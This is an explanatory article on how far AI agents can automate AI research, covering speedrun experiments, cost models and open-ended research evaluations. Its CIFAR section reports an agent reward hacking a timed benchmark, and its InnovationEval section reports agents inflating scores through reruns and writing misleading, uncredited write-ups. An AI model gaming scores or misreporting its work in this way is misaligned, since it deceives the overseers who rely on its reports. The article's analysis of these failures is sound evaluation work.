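OpenAI and Anthropic have much better data than anyone else, but both sell coding agents and profit when people believe the agents are extremely useful. A story about researchers handing most of their work to agents helps sell them. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about what businesses can achieve with its models, without explaining that it measures running time.

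But the companies also have reasons not to report a very large acceleration, since doing so invites regulation and means explaining why they aren't slowing down. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a doubling. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

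The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

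METR could say this because Anthropic gave it access to staff and internal data. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, and OpenAI's figures have had no comparable check.

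METR's review still falls short of an audit that others could verify. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. METR also had the right to disclose the removal, and did so. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

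OpenAI wants a law that would require AI companies to publish measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. Those evaluators could start by checking the 26% figure: draw a random sample of the tasks that Claude reported leading, and ask the people who supervised those tasks whether they agree.

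## Can AI agents improve a training method when the score is easy to check?

Figures from AI companies are hard to verify because someone has to judge whether each piece of work succeeded. When the aim is to make a training program faster, success can be measured by timing the program. An agent can then be wrong almost every time and still be useful, since a failed attempt uses only computing time. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that it tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped, and that together these improved the training time by about 11%.

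Improving a training method when the score is easy to check is among the parts of AI research best suited to agents. Success at it is therefore only weak evidence that agents can do research that has no fixed score, but failure would be a bad sign for their ability to do the rest of AI research.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known public contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million weights on text from the web. They race to bring the model's loss down to 3.28 on text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is about as uncertain as choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change nearly everything except the chips and the target.

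Karpathy's original program needed 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025 contestants had cut this to 3 minutes, and later that year to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record was 86 seconds in March 2026 and 6.7 seconds by the end of October.

The contest resembles the early stages of real model development closely enough that one of its inventions is now used to train large models. In October 2024, a contestant introduced Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. Most of the weights form large grids, and the usual adjustment to a grid is strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon evens out these strengths. It cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it.

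But Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the contest's model, and many tricks that improve a small model don't help a very large one. Contestants also don't have to decide what to work on, and they can test an idea in a few minutes, while a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to learn whether a change works at full scale.

### Shallow changes and new ideas

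In April 2026 a METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified the 77 records set up to that March by how original they were:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using a ready-made library | Installing a newer version of the training software |
| Moderate | Adapting a known technique, which takes expertise | Processing more text at a time as training goes on |
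| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of an old one | Giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |

Training had become 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate changes alone made it about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of only 1.5. So an agent without original ideas could in principle contribute a lot. But many of the early gains came from techniques that researchers elsewhere had already invented, and contestants have now used most of these. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of those since January 2025.

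Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. For another, an agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents lack ideas. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random will include none about 20% of the time. The records also don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them.

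### When people become the better buy

In a July 2026 study, METR compared how much improvement an agent and a person each produce for the same amount of money. METR ran the agents itself and counted what they cost. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and the person produce equal improvement. The agent produces more on smaller budgets, and the person produces more on larger ones.

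METR first estimated how much it cost for humans to improve the training time. Two of the most prolific contestants described their work on six records, which took about 142 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled up the estimates because they were too low for the six records it could compare. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. Most of the time went into failed attempts. For one record, a contestant spent three days over Christmas trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked.

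The price of a 1% improvement barely changed as the record time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, even though improvements usually get harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

Next, METR gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the 86-second record. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that were fast only by luck. METR therefore ran the promising versions again, more than 40 times each. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be due to chance, so both models have an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

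The horizon is the point where two curves cross on a graph of improvement against money. The human curve is a straight line that rises 1% for every $2,500. The curve for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six, rose faster at first and then flattened. At $3,300, both were at about 1.3%. With $10,000, people would have reached about 4%, while Opus 4.8 reached about 1.5%.

The horizons depend heavily on what METR assumes about the cost of human work:

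| | Lasting gain | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | If it costs $2,500 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The true cost may well be above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. But the agents' gains were small regardless of what the human work cost.

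The models' changes were also not all usable. The contest's maintainer reviewed those from the two newest models and would have accepted about 70% of them, accounting for 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganised data loading, which the model had identified as a problem by timing each step, but described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes were fitted so closely to the target that they would be useless elsewhere. For example, one froze part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of 3.28.

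METR concluded that agents working alone had so far barely affected progress in the contest. Its scaffold was wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most bills, but cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have raised the maximum gain by much. A more important limitation is that the study didn't test people working with agents, which is how AI companies mostly use them.

### Why a second run adds little

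If an agent beats a person at $1,000, a company would still gain less than it might expect from running it ten times. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that, at present, agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. There are few tasks in between, where spending more on the agent would eventually get the job done.

Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both of METR, modeled this as apple picking, where the apples are possible improvements. People can reach the whole tree, but the agent is a robot that can reach only the lower part. It picks faster than people until the low apples run out.

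apples left = λ × e^(−*ph* − *qa*) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*ph*)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *h* and *a* are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and *p* and *q* are how fast people and the robot find apples. The first part of the formula covers low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers high apples, which only people can pick.

Take a tree with 100 apples, 40 of them within the robot's reach. Suppose that $1,000 buys enough human work to find about 5% of the remaining apples, or enough agent work to find about 39% of the remaining low ones (*p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.5, with money in thousands of dollars). The number of apples picked is then:

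| Budget | Agent alone | People alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| $4,000 | 35 | 18 | 35 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 39 | 52 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 63 | 71 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is just over $10,000. Spending another $10,000 on a second run adds less than one apple, because the first run already picked the low branches. Spending that money on people instead adds 24 apples.

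The best plan is to spend the first $3,600 on the agent and everything after that on people. The agent picks 33 apples for that money, which would have cost $8,100 in human work, so it saves $4,500. After the switch, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per $1,000 as they would have without the agent, so the project stays $4,500 ahead but doesn't get any faster.

The apple-picking model differs from forecasts that treat AI as multiplying researchers' productivity, where a better model permanently speeds up research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents gives a single jump, and the next jump has to wait for agents that can find harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty show that this could still become recursive self-improvement if the improvements found by one generation extended the next one's reach by more than the previous step had. That requires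 many fairly simple improvements that nobody has found yet.

The apple-tree model leaves out some things that would help agents. A human discovery can create new easy improvements for them to find, for instance when a new optimiser comes with a dozen settings to tune. People also find improvements faster with AI's help. And in METR's runs, the newer AI models didn't stop making progress as abruptly as the robot does. Each doubling of spending kept adding roughly the same small gain, at least into the thousands of dollars.

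### Catching up with the best optimiser

A month after METR's study, agents did far better in a similar experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and rents out computing power. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run with eight chips and no internet access. The experiment used a different track of the speedrun, one that counts training steps instead of seconds. In each step, the model being trained reads a batch of text and adjusts its weights once. The agents were mainly limited to changing the optimiser and its settings.

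They started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result, which the contest had not yet confirmed, needed 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. A selection of the results:

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
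| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Chance also affected the results. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day, about as much as GPT-5.5 gained in total. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. So the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little, but Fable 5's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

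Nearly all the models came up with the same ideas, but the best models tested them more carefully. Weak models gave up on an idea after a single unlucky run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Strong models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Careful experimentation is a research skill that coding benchmarks hardly test.

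The gap between this result and METR's is smaller than it looks, because "82% of the gap" and "a 1.5% gain" are different units. As a share of the original steps, Fable 5 saved 17%, Opus 4.8 about 8% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. GPT-5.5's figure is not far from the 1% it achieved for METR. Several differences probably explain the rest:

- **Starting point.** METR's agents had to beat code that 77 earlier records had refined, some of them already with an agent's help. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the best human method, with many low apples still on the tree.
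- **Models.** METR's study did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5.
- **Budget.** METR stopped at $10,000 and five days. Prime Intellect set no such limit, and Fable 5 needed the extra time. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so.
- **Track.** A change that saves steps can make each step slower. That would count against it in METR's version of the contest but not in Prime Intellect's.

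Even without internet access, Prime Intellect's agents may also have used some answers from their training data. In METR's early trials from a 2024 starting point, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, so METR moved the start to March 2026.

So Prime Intellect mostly tested how well agents rediscover what people have already done, while METR mostly tested how well they go beyond it. Even Fable 5 produced no fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards many small improvements.

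An earlier experiment suggests that agents get further when they can build on people's latest work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same track with knowledge of the human records. Both beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930. By August, a person had claimed 2,600. The May results are hard to compare with GPT-5.5's poor result in August, because the two agents in May made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 chip-hours between them, while GPT-5.5's best run in August used about 200 chip-hours.

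### Bending the rules in the CIFAR speedrun

Agents have also set a record in an image-recognition contest, though part of their apparent gain came from cheating. In the CIFAR speedrun, contestants race to train a network on a single chip to sort tiny pictures into ten categories with 94% accuracy. The record was 1.98 seconds. In July 2026, researchers gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each to beat it, without internet access.

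Fable 5 beat the record by cutting the time to 1.83 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. It began training on pictures shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels across, which take less computation, and moved to full size later. In METR's terms the idea is imported, because people had long used it in contests with larger pictures, though nobody had brought it to this one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record. Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea but never tested it, because it misidentified the idea as part of an existing solution.

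The clock Fable 5 saw while working showed an improvement of about 22%. Much of the difference came from reward hacking. Fable 5 moved image preparation to before the clock started. It paused for a minute before each timed run so that the chip could cool down and run faster. In some attempts it repeatedly submitted nearly identical code, hoping to land on a faster machine. It often turned to these methods after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold had prompted it to continue. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for other changes, so it apparently distinguished these methods from real progress.

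The researchers had to inspect the solution by hand and rerun it 200 times to measure the real gain. So a score that a computer can check in two seconds may still take people a long time to verify. Stricter rules can help. Prime Intellect fixed the random numbers for each official test and locked the grading program, because agents in its earlier runs had exploited the number of tests and the option to stop them early. Its monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

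### A large idea in October

The biggest recent advance in the NanoGPT speedrun came from a person, Herman Brunborg. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how the record fell from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds on 28 October. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the eight H100 chips did the training. Brunborg used them to build a huge table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence of tokens in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them, so it no longer has to memorise stock phrases or famous quotations.

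This one record cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. That equals nearly 180 successive improvements of 1%. At METR's price of $2,500 each, those improvements would have cost about $440,000, compared with the roughly $250,000 METR estimated for all the human work on the contest up to April 2026.

METR had warned that expenditure horizons work best where progress is smooth, and from January 2025 until the spring, no record had brought a gain of more than 8%. A horizon measured against such small steps leaves out the chance that a person will have an idea like Brunborg's, and it would also undervalue an agent that had one. People in the contest can use AI too, so a record set by a person may not be unaided human work.

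The idea's value outside the contest is less clear. The speedrun is scored only on time, so using the idle processors and the table doesn't hurt the score. A company that serves a model to millions of users would have to pay for every lookup of the hints, and a model large enough to learn the stock phrases without the hints would gain less from having them.

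## Can AI agents carry out an open-ended research project?

Most research projects begin with only a question, whereas a speedrun provides a goal, a working program and a timer. The researcher has to choose which ideas to try, decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when an approach has failed. In 2026, two groups tested whether AI agents could do all of this on their own. The agents handled the engineering well, but their results were much worse than what people had achieved on the same problems.

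### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for further training a language model. The new method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently invented, as a yardstick.

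*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO to address a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, where a grade shows whether an answer is wrong but not where the mistake is. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's credit is its grade minus the average. If two of eight attempts at writing a program pass, every token in those two gets a credit of +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25, even if a failed program contains only one mistake. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

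SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the training program shows the model an error message, or a correct answer from another attempt, and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the model had to write a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was to leave out *n*. Given this feedback, the model assigns a much lower probability to "+ 1" and about the same probability as before to the rest. Suppose the probability of "+ 1" falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Its credit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, or about −2.1. Tokens whose probability hasn't changed get zero credit, so the training corrects the mistake without changing the rest of the answer.

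A small open model trained with SDPO solved 48.8% of a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

Epoch AI's test had to use a method that was new to the models, because a model that had read about SDPO could pass from memory. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That was enough for about 125 typical runs from the human team's science experiments, which used four chips for about six hours each.

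On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and anyone with that extra time could have run the old method for longer. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar training times, counting only the improvements that the task allowed, and the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this small gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

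The comparison holds the agents to a rather high standard, because Epoch AI picked a human project that had succeeded. Many research teams with the same goal and budget would not have found anything as good as SDPO. One invention is also a small sample. But neither objection explains why both models overstated their results.

### Getting a gain from a useless method

When the models made no progress, they reran training with almost no changes. A rerun can score slightly higher even when the program is no better, because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples.

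Suppose the existing method scores 60 on average and an agent's new method is exactly as good. Five runs of the new method might score 58.9, 60.7, 59.5, 61.3 and 59.6. They average 60, but an agent that reports only the best run can claim a gain of 1.3 points. More runs make the false gain larger. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, and the best of fifty about 2.2.

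Researchers can prevent this by giving the old method the same number of tries or, as METR did in its speedrun study, by rerunning the winning version and ignoring its first score.

Transcripts show that both Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

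Both write-ups also explained at length how the new method worked, although it did little or nothing, and barely acknowledged the existing methods it was based on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods. The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, and omissions are harder to catch than false statements because a reader has to know what is missing.

METR had already caught Sol cheating often in June, and according to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its own system card that GPT-5.6 sometimes fabricated research results. People's instructions may make the problem worse. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a study of agents that try to rediscover known findings, the instructions for writing up the results ask for the strongest findings to be "presented confidently without unnecessary hedging".

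Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the models meant to deceive or were confused. Either way, a company would have to check every result. If a hundred agents each reported a better training method and only two worked, finding those two would mean repeating the main experiment a hundred times.

### When the models already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI used these models to test whether agents can implement an idea from their training data when they don't have to invent it.

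GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It did not credit the method in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. None of the models matched the original result, even though Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper.

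A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole explanation. The idea behind SDPO can be explained in a paragraph, but making it work takes many smaller decisions. For example, Hübotter and colleagues found that training was much more stable if the teacher changed more slowly than the student. An agent that gets such a detail wrong may get poor results even when the method is good.

The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 worried that they couldn't trust an agent's report that a method had failed. In Fable 5.1's case, we know the method works because people had already published it. If the method had been new, a company might have believed the agent and abandoned a valuable idea.

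Agents have much less trouble following a procedure that people have already worked out. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol independently post-trained a smaller model, Luna (post-training is the training that follows pretraining). According to The Decoder, a researcher gave Sol a fairly vague prompt to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that everything was running. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. This work contributes to AI development, but it consists mostly of running experiments rather than designing them.

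### Two questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve, but many research questions don't come with one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tried what it calls a shadow evaluation. The researchers took the main question from a paper that was written but not yet public, had an agent work on it, and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

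They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The first was about whether a chatbot's personality traits can be separated and adjusted by changing the model's weights. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differs from the old, for instance when a hospital starts treating different kinds of patients. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly.

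The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and full internet access. The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| **Overall** | **2/6 (reject)** | **1/6 (strong reject)** |

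David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected most to its main conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work, which the agent reached after trying a few and finding that none did. The agent did produce an alarm that beat two published ones on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

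The agents handled the engineering much better than Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in an endless loop of errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Their literature reviews impressed the authors, and their first ideas resembled the ones the authors had started with.

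### Where the projects went wrong

Having good ideas didn't help the agents much, because they gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It still had more than four days left.

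Small experiments often miss real improvements. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 50 examples each. The new method will look no better than the old one about a third of the time. With 2,000 examples each, this would almost never happen. An agent that starts with its most ambitious idea and drops each idea after one weak test will tend to end up with its least interesting one. Africa reported this pattern in an agent whose hypotheses became narrower and duller as it discarded them.

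In InnovationEval, the models made the opposite mistake and treated random variation as a real improvement. In both cases, they acted on a result without first checking how strong the evidence was.

The agents could have recovered, because other AI models pointed out many of the problems. The agents sent drafts to several AI reviewers. One of these, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and made many of the same criticisms as the human authors. It noted that testing six hand-designed signals for the alarm does not show that no signal works, which was essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over with a different approach, although they could have launched a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They also gave too much weight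 to the one lenient outside tool.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise bad research, companies could use the reviewers' verdicts to train agents to do better. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. There is also reason to doubt AI models' judgement of ideas. *MLRC-Bench (2025)*, a test based on machine-learning research competitions, found that a language model's ratings of ideas' novelty were a poor guide to how well the ideas worked.

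The agents weren't short of time or money. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Both also ignored explicit instructions. They exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and only one used the paid review that the researchers gave each agent.

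However, the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. When Kirgis and colleagues later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the question about the alarm, it stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. But in InnovationEval, the same model had rerun its training to inflate its score. Sol may have behaved differently because InnovationEval gave it a number to raise, though a handful of runs can't establish this.

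### How much two rejections prove

Before the experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". An agent with that chance on each paper would still fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and a 30% success rate would look implausible only after nine failures in a row. So the two rejections show that agents can't do this kind of research reliably, but don't rule out that they sometimes can. The low scores and the similar failures in both projects make the evidence against the agents somewhat stronger than the count alone does.

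The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Any resulting bias would matter more if the papers had been close to acceptance. The AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers also rejected them, though less firmly.

Kirgis and colleagues might have been biased. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their views on recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. The paper itself says that some of the core team consider imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, recorded everyone's predictions in advance and published the reviews. Their explanation of the agents' failures depends more on their views than the failures themselves do. They describe the main problem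 as a lack of creativity and judgement, while some of their co-authors think the agents simply became fixed on an early conclusion.

The scaffold is a more serious concern. A fault in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Each restart lost some of what the agent was tracking, which could easily make it forget instructions. Outside experts quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, thought a scaffold with stricter controls would have prevented some of the failures.

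Kirgis and colleagues partly answered this with the GPT-5.6 Sol run, which used OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Most of the same failures appeared. Sol did use a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it managed its budget just as badly in the other direction, spending all $3,000 in a little over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers had also asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after some trial runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, and they didn't help. A scaffold carefully designed for research might still do better, since neither attempt involved much design work.

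Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as the researcher, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. If Epoch AI used the limited version, InnovationEval may understate what the full model can do. The limits can't have blocked all such work, though, because Fable 5 did better than any other model in Prime Intellect's optimiser experiment.

### Papers that reviewers accepted

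Reviewers have accepted a few AI-written papers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know which papers were AI-written. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed to. *Nature* published a paper on the upgraded system in March 2026. Another company, Intology, says its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, a leading venue for language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

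These cases show that an AI system can sometimes produce a paper that passes review, but they are weaker evidence that it can do good research reliably, because conference review involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Companies can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a company that submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three, so its result is more informative than an acceptance from an unknown number of attempts.

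Studies with larger samples have found weaker results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports a December 2026 study of 135 AI-generated papers. The researchers found integrity problems in 114, and none of the 135 met all of their criteria. A month earlier, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges that required agents to design their own experiments and measurements.

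New ideas also seem to be rare. *Beyond Final Scores (2026)* examined 252 of the best solutions that agents had produced for AI R&D tasks and judged only three novel. Most solutions combined known techniques, and agents that departed from these were more likely to exploit a scoring loophole than to find something new. Most human research also combines known techniques, so the figure is hard to interpret without the same count for people. METR's classification of the NanoGPT speedrun records isn't comparable, because it used a different definition and left out failed attempts.

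### Can agents learn research judgement?

Some of these weaknesses may arise because companies train models mostly on tasks with a clear right answer. If so, training on less clear-cut tasks should help. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small model they called Faraday in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*.

Faraday was trained on 100 well-known papers, with one results graph blacked out at a time. It had to read the paper, run a version of the experiment small enough to finish in an hour, and redraw the missing graph. Faraday made the scientific decisions and left the programming to GPT-5.5, a much larger model. An AI judge graded how closely the graph matched the original, how faithfully the experiment tested the paper's claim, how well Faraday used its computing budget, and whether it had cheated. These grades were then used to train Faraday by reinforcement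 learning.

Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks similar to those it had trained on. It also did better on 60% of papers that applied AI to other sciences, which it hadn't trained on, with an average advantage of 6% over Opus 4.8 and 8% over GPT-5.5. Human experts reviewed cases in which the judge had preferred Faraday and agreed with the judge. Faraday was also less likely to take shortcuts that made its results look better, and it made experiments smaller while preserving their purpose.

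GPT-5.5 did Faraday's programming, so Faraday's improvement over GPT-5.5 alone must have come mainly from better direction. Poor research judgement is therefore unlikely to be a fixed limit of language models. But the gains are modest, and the tasks took an hour and came with a published paper that described the method and the claim to test. Faraday didn't have to choose a question or recover from several days of failure, the parts of research that the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst.

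Newer models may already be better at learning from failure. Kirgis and colleagues supported their conclusions with an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models failed to improve at a complicated board game, even after 30 attempts with a notepad for recording lessons. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games. A game gives much quicker and clearer feedback than a research project. Still, a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues cited in August had begun to disappear by the end of the year, so their results for Opus 4.8 may not describe the newest models.

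We also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies might make rapid progress through problems with a measurable goal, such as making training cheaper. Clark similarly argues that AI mostly advances through engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress on measurable problems but doubt that it would lead to broad self-improvement. If Clark is right, the agents' failures matter much less for the pace of AI progress, because people could keep choosing the questions while agents did most of the remaining work.

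## If AI can solve famous mathematical problems, why not those of AI research?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published an AI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is also correct. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

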